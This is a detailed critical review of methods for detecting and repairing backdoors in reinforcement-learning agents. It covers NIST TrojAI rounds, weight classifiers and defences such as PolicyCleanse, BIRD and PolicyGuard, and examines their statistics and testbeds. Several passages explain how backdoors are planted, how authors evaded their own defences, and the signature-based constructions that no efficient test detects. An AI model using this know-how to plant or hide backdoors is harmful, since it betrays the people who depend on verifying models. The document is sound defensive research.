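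These averages cover only detectors that met three requirements. Reese and colleagues required a cross-entropy below 0.5, an ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and a result for more than half of the agents. This filter suited their purpose because they wanted capable detectors to study, but the averages don't show how well a typical entry did.

The filter also favours lucky scores, because it selects detectors using the same test scores that go into the averages. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an ROC-AUC of 0.80 on 24 trojaned and 24 clean agents has a standard error of 0.065. A detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.80 would therefore score above 0.85 about one time in five, and a team that submits many versions has many chances to do so. Two teams supplied 14 of the 17 detectors in the Colorful Memory average, but giving each team equal weight only raises the average from 0.947 to 0.955.

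The difference between 0.947 and 0.950 is not meaningful with so few agents. Even on 80 agents, a single detector's score of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.025. Randomized LavaWorld was probably easier for the detectors that passed, and they may have had more labelled agents to learn from.

Detectors with a high ROC-AUC did not always give usable probabilities. In Randomized LavaWorld, six detectors from the Perspecta team had an average ROC-AUC of 0.999, so they almost always ranked trojaned agents above clean ones. But their average cross-entropy was 0.448, compared with 0.69 for answering 0.5 every time. A user checking a single agent would have found these probabilities hard to interpret.

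The first LavaWorld round is missing from this analysis, probably because Reese and colleagues left out rounds that entrants had solved too quickly. Several detectors separated that round's agents almost perfectly.

### Detectors that only read the weights

The best-documented detectors from the agent rounds examine an agent's weights without running it, using a classifier trained on the round's labelled agents.

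One of these methods summarises each layer's weights using statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. These statistics form one row of numbers per agent, and a standard classifier, such as a random forest, learns to tell trojaned agents from clean ones. The method reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld. The whole run took about ten minutes, or under three seconds per agent if it covered the 238 test agents.

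Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, use the weights themselves. They put an agent's weights into one long vector w and fit a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·w + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the agent is trojaned, and training on the labelled agents sets the vector v and the number b. A network usually has far more weights than there are labelled agents, so fitting all of v at once would not work. Huster and colleagues therefore first choose the 25 blocks of weights that individually best separate trojaned agents from clean ones, then pick from these the 1,000 individual weights that best rank the labelled agents. They also divide each block by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale don't hide other differences. For models fine-tuned from a common original, they subtract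 the original's weights.

Another problem is that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves their weights to new positions in w but doesn't change the network's behaviour. Two agents trained from different random starting weights will have their neurons in unrelated orders, so the 500th weight in one doesn't correspond to the 500th weight in the other.

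Huster and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. The 500th weight is then always the 500th smallest in its block, whatever the original order, and the classifier compares the shapes of the distributions. Sorting discards the information about which neurons connect to which, but it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of image classifiers trained from scratch and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. It made the results worse for fine-tuned classifiers, whose neurons stay roughly in the order of the original model.

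A third method describes each layer by histograms of its weights and eigenvalues. It feeds these to a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

| Method | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Histograms | 0.98 | Not reported |
| Linear classifier, unsorted | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Linear classifier, sorted | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Best competing entry listed by Huster and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.0 |

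Weight analysis did worse in the second round, on Randomized LavaWorld. Reese and colleagues argue that a large network can spread a backdoor thinly over many weights, whereas in a small one individual weights have to change more. The average Randomized LavaWorld agent is about 200 times as large as the average LavaWorld agent (56 gigabytes for 814 agents, against 0.23 gigabytes for 714), which fits this explanation. But the trigger changed too, so it isn't clear that size was the reason.

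Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger, arguably the most successful approach across the programme. Weight analysis is much faster, but it outputs only the probability that an agent has a backdoor. It doesn't give users a candidate trigger that they could show the agent to check the result.

### Backdoors or traces of the training recipe

These classifiers learn whatever separates the two labelled groups, which in a TrojAI round differ in more than the backdoor. The trojaned agents also trained under a different reward and, in Colorful Memory, probably for longer. Either difference could change the weights in ways that a backdoor planted by other means would not.

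This is hard to rule out because nobody has a good explanation of what the classifiers pick up. Huster and colleagues found that the overall size of an image classifier's weights was no better than chance at telling trojaned networks from clean ones, even though a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the size of each block's weights separately was right 64 per cent of the time. They admit that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

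Sorting should matter most for agents that start from random weights, as TrojAI's did, yet the unsorted classifier did as well as the sorted one on LavaWorld and slightly better on Randomized LavaWorld. An unsorted classifier can only work if some positions in the vector mean the same thing in every agent. These may include the biases of the output layer, since each belongs to a fixed action, and the last bias of the value network, if the file includes one, which partly reflects how much reward the agent expects in general. A classifier that relied on these biases could be detecting the altered rewards, or the agent's general habits, without detecting any response to the trigger. This is only a guess, but checking which 1,000 weights the method selected would largely settle it.

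Huster and colleagues provide better evidence that the classifiers don't just memorise one trigger. They trained 400 small networks to recognise items of clothing, some of them trojaned with either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger. They fitted the sorted classifier to clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger. The ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the type of network and which trigger was used for fitting. The weights of networks with different triggers therefore have something in common, but this could still be a by-product of the poisoned-data procedure used to make both kinds.

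The linear classifier failed when the training and test models differed in more than their triggers. In a 2023 object detection round, where the models also came from different distributions, all seven versions of the classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Weight statistics reached 0.75. According to Huster and colleagues, only one technique scored above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

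An evaluator could test whether a detector responds to how agents were trained, rather than to the backdoor, by training a third group of agents. These would see the trigger as often as the trojaned agents do and train for as long, but always with the ordinary reward, so they would learn to ignore the trigger. If the detector still flagged them, it would be responding to the training procedure. This control can't rule out that the detector responds to traces of the altered reward, which are harder to separate from the backdoor because the altered reward creates it.

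### Which agents the detectors got wrong

Reese and colleagues also looked for kinds of agents that the detectors tended to misjudge. They recorded whether each detector that passed the threshold was right about each test agent. They then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict this from properties such as the agent's average reward and network size. They estimated how much each property mattered using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that led to it.

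Reese and colleagues drew no conclusions from the trees for Randomized LavaWorld because they reproduced the detectors' results poorly, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 53 per cent. The average was 97 per cent for Colorful Memory and 100 per cent for Modified Safety Gymnasium. The two higher scores are less reassuring than they look, because Reese and colleagues tested the trees on the same agents used to build them and did not limit the trees' depth. With enough questions, a tree can single out each of 48 agents and memorise the answer.

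| Round | Comparison | Agents | Detectors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful Memory | Ordinary reward below 0.915, or higher | 8 and 40 | 95% and 85% |
| Colorful Memory | Attack success below 100%, or 100% | 24 and 24 | 89% and 85% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Ordinary success below 98.5%, or higher | 43 and 37 | 94% and 84% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Shallower or deeper network | 40 and 40 | 95% and 84% |
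| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Wider or narrower network | 40 and 40 | 94% and 85% |

Reese and colleagues conclude that agents with higher rewards and success rates were harder to classify, as were deeper and narrower networks.

The result for attack success has a simpler explanation. Of the 48 Colorful Memory agents, 24 have an attack success of 100 per cent and 24 fall below it. Trojaned agents in this environment had to show the planted behaviour every time to qualify, and clean agents almost never show it, so the first group is almost certainly the trojaned agents and the second the clean ones. If so, the figures mean only that the detectors missed trojaned agents slightly more often than they wrongly flagged clean ones. They are not evidence that strong backdoors are harder to find than weak ones.

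Something similar may explain the result for ordinary reward. Clean Colorful Memory agents generally earned less than trojaned ones, so the eight agents below 0.915 were probably all clean. The detectors classified these eight correctly more often than they did clean agents in general. This could be because the detectors partly relied on signs of how long an agent had trained, but eight agents are too few to tell.

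The comparison of network sizes is sounder, as long as each size had equal numbers of clean and trojaned agents. It only partly supports the idea that backdoors are harder to detect in large networks. Deeper networks were harder to classify, but so were narrower ones, which have fewer weights.

The published counts behind all of these percentages are larger than the number of agents tested. The analysis lists 816 judgements for Colorful Memory because 17 detectors each judged 48 agents. Its most striking figure, 29 per cent accuracy when the End Trigger was one particular colour pattern, is 5 correct judgements out of 17, all about the same agent. A single agent isn't enough to tell whether the pattern or something else made it hard to classify.

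That agent may not have been trojaned. If clean agents had no trigger settings, at least 24 of the 48 agents would lack an End Trigger pattern, but the analysis lists only 16 without one. This suggests that the evaluation team assigned patterns to clean agents too.

The published margins of error treat every judgement as independent. They can't be, because detectors often make the same mistakes, especially when one team has submitted seven versions. The usual correction for grouped data is

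effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judgements, k is the number per agent, and ρ is the correlation between two detectors' results on the same agent. If ρ were 0.5, the 408 judgements about the 24 agents with full attack success would be worth 408/9, or about 45. The margin on their 85 per cent would grow from 3.5 points to 10.5, and the gap between the two halves could easily be chance. The gap between deeper and shallower networks holds up better, at about two standard errors under the same assumption.

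### From one round to the next

Reese and colleagues tested for overfitting by comparing detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets of an image round from February 2021. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but badly on the hidden test and holdout sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. Judged on the training models alone, the earlier submissions would have looked better. None of the teams examined did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they do not seem to have learned much about the test models from repeated submissions.

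They also ran detectors from three consecutive image rounds on models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors did well on round 3 and poorly on rounds 2 and 4. According to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the round 3 models were identical to those in round 2 except for added adversarial training, which makes a classifier harder to fool with small changes to its input. A single change in training may therefore have been enough to make these detectors perform poorly. Another team's round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and fairly well on round 3.

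This cross-round test did not include agents. Including them would have ruled out many weight-based detectors, because the robot car's network and a LavaWorld agent's network have different layers, and a classifier fitted to the weights of one cannot process the weights of the other. Huster and colleagues apply the same method to every round, but they train a new classifier for each round and network architecture. Their results show that the method works on many tasks when labelled models are available. How well a trained detector would perform on agents from an environment it was not trained on remains unknown.

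Supplying the labelled models is a serious obstacle outside a competition. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 for each classifier, and many of their classifiers did poorly in a language round with about 23. Someone who wanted to check a downloaded Randomized LavaWorld agent would therefore need about 25 clean and 25 trojaned agents of the same architecture. Training produced working backdoors in that environment 13 per cent of the time, so the trojaned agents alone would take about 190 training runs. A user who has the compute for this could train a clean agent instead of downloading one.

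The agent rounds show that programs can separate unseen agents into clean and trojaned, given labelled agents from the same round. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that scores apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

Software changes make it harder to test whether detectors from one round work on a later one. Reese and colleagues tried to run older image detectors on a later round, but the detectors could not load the newer models because PyTorch, the software library they used, had changed.

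The data for a cross-round test on agents are now public. NIST released the Randomized LavaWorld holdout set in August 2025, and its Colorful Memory test set is also available. The histogram method is a natural first candidate because its designers wanted it to work on unfamiliar architectures. A researcher could train it on LavaWorld, then test it on Randomized LavaWorld, which has a similar task but a different trigger, and then on Colorful Memory. Because these agents are no longer hidden, the researcher would have to finalize the detector before seeing its scores on them.

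## Defences tested on their authors' own trojaned agents

Outside TrojAI, researchers who publish a defence usually train the trojaned agents themselves, and they also decide what counts as success.

### Removing the trigger from the observation

The projection defence that Bharti and colleagues published in 2022 comes with a mathematical guarantee. Each clean observation is a list of D numbers, such as pixel values. From a collection of them, standard linear algebra gives D perpendicular directions, u₁ to u_D, ordered from the one in which the clean observations vary most to the one in which they vary least. The first d of these span the safe subspace, E. In the notation of *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), the projection is

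Proj_E = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ

and the agent acts on Proj_E s instead of the observation s.

If a trigger adds a pattern f to the observation s, and f lies entirely in the discarded directions, then Proj_E(s + f) = Proj_E s, so the agent receives the same input with or without the trigger. For example, if observations consist of three numbers and the third is always 0 in clean play, the projection removes a trigger that sets the third number to 1. If the trigger also adds 0.2 to the first number, that 0.2 remains, and the agent may respond to it.

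The projection also deletes any ordinary detail in the discarded directions, so the theory assumes that clean observations extend only a limited distance in those directions. *ORAN-DEFEND* also assumes that the policy is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the observation by a distance x changes the output by at most Lx. The defended agent's output then differs from the original agent's by at most L times the length of the deleted part. For triggers that lie entirely in the discarded directions, this gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with enough clean observations, the defended agent will very likely do almost as well as the original.

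The number of clean observations the defence needs depends on the task. The mobile-network experiments in *ORAN-DEFEND* normally used 2,048, but the defence still recovered all of the lost performance with 8. Eight observations span at most eight directions, so that controller must need very few. Atari is much harder because an agent that receives four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 input numbers. Chen, Chin and colleagues allowed the projection defence 12,000 clean steps on Atari games, which can span at most 12,000 directions. With inputs of that size, the defence would discard more than half of all directions, whether or not they mattered to the game.

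### Searching for a trigger

In each training episode, the PolicyCleanse opponent acts for a set number of steps, 10 against humanoids and 40 against ants. Its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. It then stands still, and gets a bonus of 1,000 if its moves were a trigger and a penalty of 1,000 if they weren't. PPO uses these rewards to improve the opponent's moves.

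Guo and colleagues trained 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each of four two-player games, and gave each trojaned agent its own random trigger. PolicyCleanse classified all of them correctly. Its success rate per random seed was much lower, at 11.6 per cent for some ant agents and 36.6 per cent for some humanoid agents. The lower rates came from agents trained to stand still or act at random when triggered, which made them lose less often than agents trained to fail quickly. Even at 11.6 per cent per seed, 25 independent seeds give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so a search over 500 seeds was very unlikely to miss a trojaned agent.

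The clean agents are a weaker control than readers might expect from their number. All the trojaned agents used LSTM networks, but in three of the four games Guo and colleagues built the clean agents from simpler networks without memory. The trojaned agents also learned by imitating recorded play. An agent trained that way may cope badly with an opponent that moves strangely, even without a backdoor. A better control would be an LSTM agent that learned by imitation from winning games only.

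Guo and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence, PolicyCleanse, by training agents to fail more slowly after the trigger and adjusting the speed until it no longer detected the backdoors. This worked in all four games, but the new backdoors were considerably less effective, and the agents took 14 to 59 per cent more steps to fail. They conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use slower backdoors. This is reasonable for a sumo match, but less so for a task in which slow losses are harmful.

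BIRD looks for a change to the observation, Δ, with one number between −1 and 1 for each pixel. Chen, Guo and colleagues draw these numbers from probability distributions and adjust the distributions to maximise

average predicted reward with Δ added − λ₁ Σ |Δᵢⱼ| − λ₂ Σ [(Δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Δᵢⱼ)² + (Δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Δᵢⱼ)²]

The λ₁ penalty favours changing only a few pixels, and the λ₂ penalty favours a solid patch over scattered dots. BIRD gets the predicted reward from the value network but does not follow the network's gradients, because doing so could produce a change that makes the prediction wrong without affecting what the agent does.

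Chen, Guo and colleagues tested BIRD in nine scenarios, with five trojaned and five clean agents in each. Four were Atari games with untargeted patch triggers, two were teams of cooperating agents in the strategy game StarCraft, and three were two-player games with BackdooRL triggers. They report F1 scores, calculated as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of trojaned agents caught, FP the number of clean agents wrongly flagged, and FN the number of trojaned agents missed. BIRD scored 1.0 on one of the StarCraft teams and 0.909 on the Atari game Q*bert. With five agents of each kind, 0.909 can only mean five caught and one false alarm.

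Its F1 score was 0.667 on You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which one humanoid tries to get past another. A detector could get that score by flagging all ten agents, or by catching three trojaned agents and raising one false alarm. The counts are worth publishing because they would distinguish these results.

BIRD's verdicts on clean agents in Space Invaders also appear inconsistent. Chen, Guo and colleagues varied the trigger's shape, size and frequency, training five new trojaned agents for each variation but reusing the same five clean agents. BIRD judges each agent separately, so its verdicts on the clean agents should not change. But the F1 scores imply no false alarms with the standard trigger, one with a circular trigger and two with a 5-by-5 patch. Either the search is random enough to give different verdicts on the same agent, or its settings changed between tests. A benchmark should run such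 a detector several times on every clean agent.

BIRD's repairs worked well on these agents. With the trigger on every frame, the trojaned Breakout agents scored 8 before repair and 269 after. Retraining them in the clean game without the recovered trigger raised the score only to 10.6. Resetting the 10 to 30 most active neurons before retraining also helped. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, repaired agents won 46.7 per cent of triggered games with the reset and 29.5 per cent without it.

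Plan2Cleanse builds a tree of possible opponent moves. At each game state, it either tries a completely random move or picks one near the best move found so far, meaning closer to that move than to any other already tried there. It then plays the game forward and passes the agent's loss back up the tree:

Q(s, a) = loss at this step + γ × the largest Q among the moves tried next

Passing back the largest value instead of the average makes sense because a single sequence that works is enough. While the agent is in use, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's latest move is close to part of a trigger it has found. If so, it simulates slight variations on the agent's action and uses the one with the best predicted result.

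Chen, Chin and colleagues trained ten trojaned agents for each of the two races and the mobile network. They also used the SleeperNets method to train Atari agents with patch triggers, but don't say how many. Their defence, Plan2Cleanse, found a trigger on 99.7 per cent of seeds for humanoids and 94.6 per cent for ants. It was also faster than PolicyCleanse, needing an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

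In the mobile network, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger on 72 per cent of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40 per cent when the phones were far from the base station. When the phones were close, the two did about equally well because the strong ordinary signal hid the trigger's effect.

These percentages are easier to reach than they look, because a seed counts as a success if any of up to 1,000 episodes produces a trigger. Random search's 59 per cent on ants requires only about one successful episode in 1,100. Chen, Chin and colleagues also don't say how many clean agents they searched as controls without finding a trigger. The "Normal" row in their results, which is zero throughout, comes from trojaned agents in ordinary play. It confirms that the program doesn't flag ordinary play as a trigger, but it doesn't measure false alarms on clean agents.

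### Watching the agent for unusual behaviour

The activation-space detector of Vyas and colleagues (2024) records the activity inside the agent's network during clean play, learns what is normal, and raises an alarm when the activity looks different. It can therefore detect a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen, as long as the network responds to it unusually. It cannot repair the agent by itself.

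For BehaviorGuard, Yu and colleagues calculate a drift score at each step,

drift = ½ Σ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

where pₖ is the probability of action k at that step, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation over clean runs. (They also add a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose there are four actions, each with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15 give a drift of 2, while 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 24.

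To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean play. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it will flag about 5 per cent of clean runs. The pattern partly reverses in two-player games, where a clean agent's drift varies a lot because its opponent's play varies, while the trojaned agents' drift was unusually steady. Yu and colleagues therefore add a measure of how quickly the drift changes.

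They claim that trojaned agents drift from the averages even when no trigger is present. Whether a defender could use this depends on where the averages come from. If they come from clean runs of the suspect agent itself, its ordinary play can't look unusual by comparison. If they come from a different agent known to be clean, the defender needs such an agent, and the drift may just reflect differences in training. In describing the method, they say only that the statistics come from "clean executions".

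With the trigger present, the trojaned Breakout agent scored 33 undefended and 518 with BehaviorGuard, more than the 445 it scored in clean play without a defence. This is surprising for such a crude override, which replaces only about half of the agent's actions during persistent drift. Scores varied by more than 100 points between episodes, so the games did not all unfold the same way, and it is unclear why a fixed list of actions helps so much. Repeating the test with randomised starting positions would be a useful check.

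PolicyGuard's uncertainty about a step depends on how little it resembles clean play. Guo and Huang turn the history of each game into a list of numbers, h, and choose a set of reference points that represent clean play. The similarity between h and a reference point z is

k(h, z) = exp(−‖h − z‖² / 2γ²)

where γ here is a length scale, not the discount factor. With a single reference point, the Gaussian process's uncertainty about h is roughly 1 − k². At a distance of 0.2γ this is 0.04, and at 2γ it is 0.98.

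Guo and Huang also offer a theorem that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than ordinary ones. It assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, which is most of what a test needs to establish. The proof also assumes that a step less similar to every reference point is always more uncertain, which can be false when there are several points. For example, suppose two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the term for uncertainty about the values at those points is left out. A step with a similarity of 0.9 to both then has an uncertainty of 0.147. A step with similarities of 0.85 and 0.6 is farther from both, yet its uncertainty is 0.134. Distant steps will usually be more uncertain in practice, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

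Those experiments cover three Atari games with targeted patch triggers and four two-player games with BackdooRL triggers, which are moves by the opponent. PolicyGuard's average ROC-AUC per step was 0.856 for the patch triggers and 0.859 for the BackdooRL triggers. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after each trigger took effect, which is a harder and more useful test than scoring every step until the agent loses. Their trojaned agents needed at least seven bad actions in a row to fail in Atari and ten in the two-player games, so an alarm within four steps would usually come in time.

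They also attacked their own defence, PolicyGuard, by choosing planted actions that it did not flag as suspicious. The agent didn't learn the backdoor until more than 40 per cent of the training data were poisoned, and by then it played noticeably worse and its triggered actions looked suspicious again.

### What the testbeds have in common

The table describes the agents behind the main results for five of these defences.

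| Defence | Environments | Triggers | Trojaned agents | Clean agents | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | 4 two-player games | Opponent's moves | 50 per game | 50 per game | The agent falls or, for ants, loses far more than against a motionless opponent |
| BIRD | 4 Atari games, 2 StarCraft teams, 3 two-player games | Patches, opponent's moves | 5 per scenario | 5 per scenario | Return drops by 90% of the largest possible difference |
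| Plan2Cleanse | 2 races, a mobile network, 2 Atari games | Opponent's moves, signal patterns, patches | 10 per environment; Atari not stated | Not stated | The agent falls, loses far more than against random moves, or drops a connection; in Atari, one screen cell decides its action |
| BehaviorGuard | 4 Atari games, 2 cooperative teams, 3 two-player games | Patches, textures, opponent's moves | "Multiple" | "Multiple" | Drift above the 95th percentile of clean runs |
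| PolicyGuard | 3 Atari games, 4 two-player games | Patches, opponent's moves | Not stated | Not stated | Triggered steps score higher than ordinary ones |

The same name can hide different measures. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both report a "trigger detection success rate" on ants, and both accept a trigger if the agent's loss exceeds

median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the reference losses from their own median. But PolicyCleanse takes its reference losses from games against a motionless opponent, and Plan2Cleanse from games against random moves. Random moves sometimes set off an ant's backdoor, so some of the Plan2Cleanse reference games may contain triggered behaviour, which would raise its pass mark. A 95 per cent success rate in one paper and 60 per cent in the other could partly reflect this difference, which is why Chen, Chin and colleagues were right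 to rerun PolicyCleanse themselves.

The number of agents tested also limits what the results can establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on five clean agents, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 50 clean agents, the limit is about 6 per cent. Only the PolicyCleanse testbed in the table comes close to what a user with a large repository would need, but its clean agents have the wrong type of network in three games out of four.

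Some of these differences are reasonable. A claim about a particular threat has to be tested against that threat. When Guo and colleagues wrote, BackdooRL was the only effective attack they knew of for two-player games, so it was sensible to test PolicyCleanse on BackdooRL's agents and two variants. Atari patches would not have tested their claim, since there is no opponent to imitate. They also chose PolicyCleanse's settings partly on a separate set of trojaned agents. Chen, Guo and colleagues set one strict threshold for all nine of their scenarios instead of tuning it for each.

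A paper can show that its defence works against the attack its authors trained, but a general ranking of defences based on that test can be misleading. Guo and Huang evaluated every rival in a clean environment where it "cannot access the backdoor signals". That condition is right for their own method, but SHINE needs episodes that contain the trigger, so its scores of about 0.8 in this test are weak evidence of how well it does its intended job.

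### When another group runs the defence

Defences that more than one group has tested give the best evidence of how much the testbed matters. The table compares two of them in Breakout. Each cell gives the average return before and after the defence.

| Defence | Who ran it | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Chen, Guo and colleagues | 298 → 142 | 8 → 140 |
| Projection | Chen, Chin and colleagues | 22.93 → 21.46 | 16.25 → 21.46 |
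| BIRD | Chen, Guo and colleagues, its authors | 298 → 320 | 8 → 269 |
| BIRD | Chen, Chin and colleagues | 22.93 → 19.90 | 16.25 → 19.90 |

BIRD far outperforms the projection defence in the first group's test, where the projection defence halves the agent's ordinary score. The projection defence does slightly better than BIRD in the second group's test and lowers the ordinary score by 6 per cent.

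Several differences could explain this. Chen, Chin and colleagues stopped each game after 550 steps, so the projection's small errors had less time to make the agent lose a life. Their trigger also lowered the score by only 29 per cent, instead of 97. They used a trigger rate of 0.2, while Chen, Guo and colleagues put the trigger on every frame. The groups may also have given the projection different amounts of clean data.

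The second group's figures need some caution because the scores for both defences are identical with and without the trigger, down to the standard deviations, and the same is true in Pong. This is possible for the projection, because the agent will play identically if the projection removes the patch completely and the games start from the same random seeds. It is harder to explain for BIRD, whose retrained agent still sees the patch, so one set of figures may have been copied into the wrong row.

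For PolicyCleanse, the gap comes from different search budgets. Guo and colleagues found triggers on about 80 per cent of humanoid seeds. Chen, Chin and colleagues found them on 61 per cent, but they allowed 1,000 episodes and say that the original figure came from 3,000. A search method's score is hard to interpret without its budget, and a curve of success against simulated steps would be more useful than a single number.

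The second group's tests of repair also gave mixed results. Under attack, trojaned humanoids won 34.7 per cent of games with no defence, 39.7 per cent after PolicyCleanse and 53.3 per cent with the group's own method, Plan2Cleanse. On ants, PolicyCleanse did better than Plan2Cleanse, with 40.3 per cent against 31.3, though random search also does well on ants.

Reported results for SHINE conflict, and it is unclear which a new user should expect. Chen, Chin and colleagues used its official code and exchanged several emails with its first author, but could not come close to matching the published Atari results and left it out of their comparison. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SHINE had the highest Breakout score under attack of any defence, 571, ahead of their own method. It was also the slowest, taking 4.8 hours to recover the trigger and about two more to retrain the agent, compared with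 35 minutes in total for BehaviorGuard.

### Several defences on one set of agents

All three 2026 papers compare several defences on shared agents. Yu and colleagues make the largest comparison, listing eight defences, including simple retraining and their own, on nine tasks. They leave 21 of the 72 combinations blank.

Two thirds of the blanks have a clear explanation. Nine are in the two-player games, because Neural Cleanse and two other defences from image classification treat each possible action as a label, which doesn't work when a humanoid chooses its joint movements from a continuous range. Five more are for the projection defence, which Yu and colleagues say supports only single agents. A benchmark that reported one average score per defence would have to leave these combinations out or count them as failures, and either would distort the ranking.

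The other seven blanks, in Pong and Seaquest, can't mean that the defence is unable to run. One is for simple retraining, which can be run in any game. Another is for BIRD in Pong, a game that Chen, Guo and colleagues list among their own tests. However, their main results table has no column for Pong, which is a clue to why the blanks are there.

Yu and colleagues' scores for BIRD and the projection defence closely follow those that Chen, Guo and colleagues published three years earlier. In the earlier Breakout test, BIRD recovered (269 − 8)/(298 − 8), or 90 per cent, of the return that the trigger had removed. Yu and colleagues used new agents that scored 445.3 without the trigger and 33.1 with it. Recovering 90 per cent of that difference would give a triggered score of 404.1, and they reported 404.0. The same calculation reproduces all 11 triggered scores for the two defences to within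 0.1. The 11 scores without the trigger match a similar conversion.

New experiments on different agents would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The most natural explanation is that these two rows are the older results converted to a new scale, though Yu and colleagues don't mention any conversion. The standard deviations don't follow the pattern, and Yu and colleagues report running times for both defences, so they may also have run the programs. Until someone repeats the experiment, these rows shouldn't count as a second, independent test of BIRD or the projection defence.

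They report that BIRD recovers 88 per cent of the lost return on ordinary attacks but only 64 per cent on a newer one that keeps its rewards within normal limits. If the 88 per cent figure comes from the older agents, some of the drop may be due to the change of agents rather than the attack.

Guo and Huang compare six defences, and the best one depends on how the backdoor was planted. On ordinary patch triggers, STRIP scored highest at 0.900, against 0.856 for their own method, PolicyGuard. STRIP blends the input with other inputs and checks whether the output stays the same, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. On the if-statement backdoors, PolicyGuard scored highest at 0.868, while STRIP scored 0.482, no better than guessing.

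In each of these comparisons, the developers of one defence trained the agents, adapted the rival defences and chose the scoring rule. They have a strong reason to get their own method working and less reason to spend weeks on someone else's. The failed attempt to reproduce SHINE suggests that even a serious effort to get another team's method working may not succeed. A shared set of agents would be more convincing if each defence's developers submitted their own program, as TrojAI's entrants did.

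## Whether success on planted triggers carries over to other backdoors

Even a shared set of agents would contain only the backdoors that its makers knew how to plant. TrojAI's trojaned agents, for example, all learned their backdoors from poisoned environments. A defence could score well by detecting traces of this kind of training, yet miss backdoors made another way. Its benchmark score would then be a poor guide to whether an agent downloaded from a stranger is safe.

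### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in classifiers that no efficient program can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that decides on loans. The program is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

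One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats each input as a message with a signature attached. The checker changes the classifier's output if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Without the key, finding an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree would require forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find such an input.

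This guarantee, called black-box undetectability, covers only testers who feed inputs to the model and look at the outputs. White-box undetectability also covers testers who have the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a white-box tester can also run every black-box test.

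Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of model, in which training starts by filling a layer with random numbers. The attacker follows the training method but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible (Continuous Learning With Errors for one kind of model, Sparse PCA for the other).

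*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these white-box proofs apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers far more models, but it assumes that the trainer applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the finished network. This method, which remains impractical, scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that several later constructions have evaded selected defences but have no white-box proof.

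An undetectable backdoor also needs a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary data, or testers would come across it. The Room Trigger in Colorful Memory appears by chance in one in 216 clean episodes, which is too often to meet this requirement.

Repair has limits too, because signature backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed. They also analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input without needing to detect anything. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

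### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

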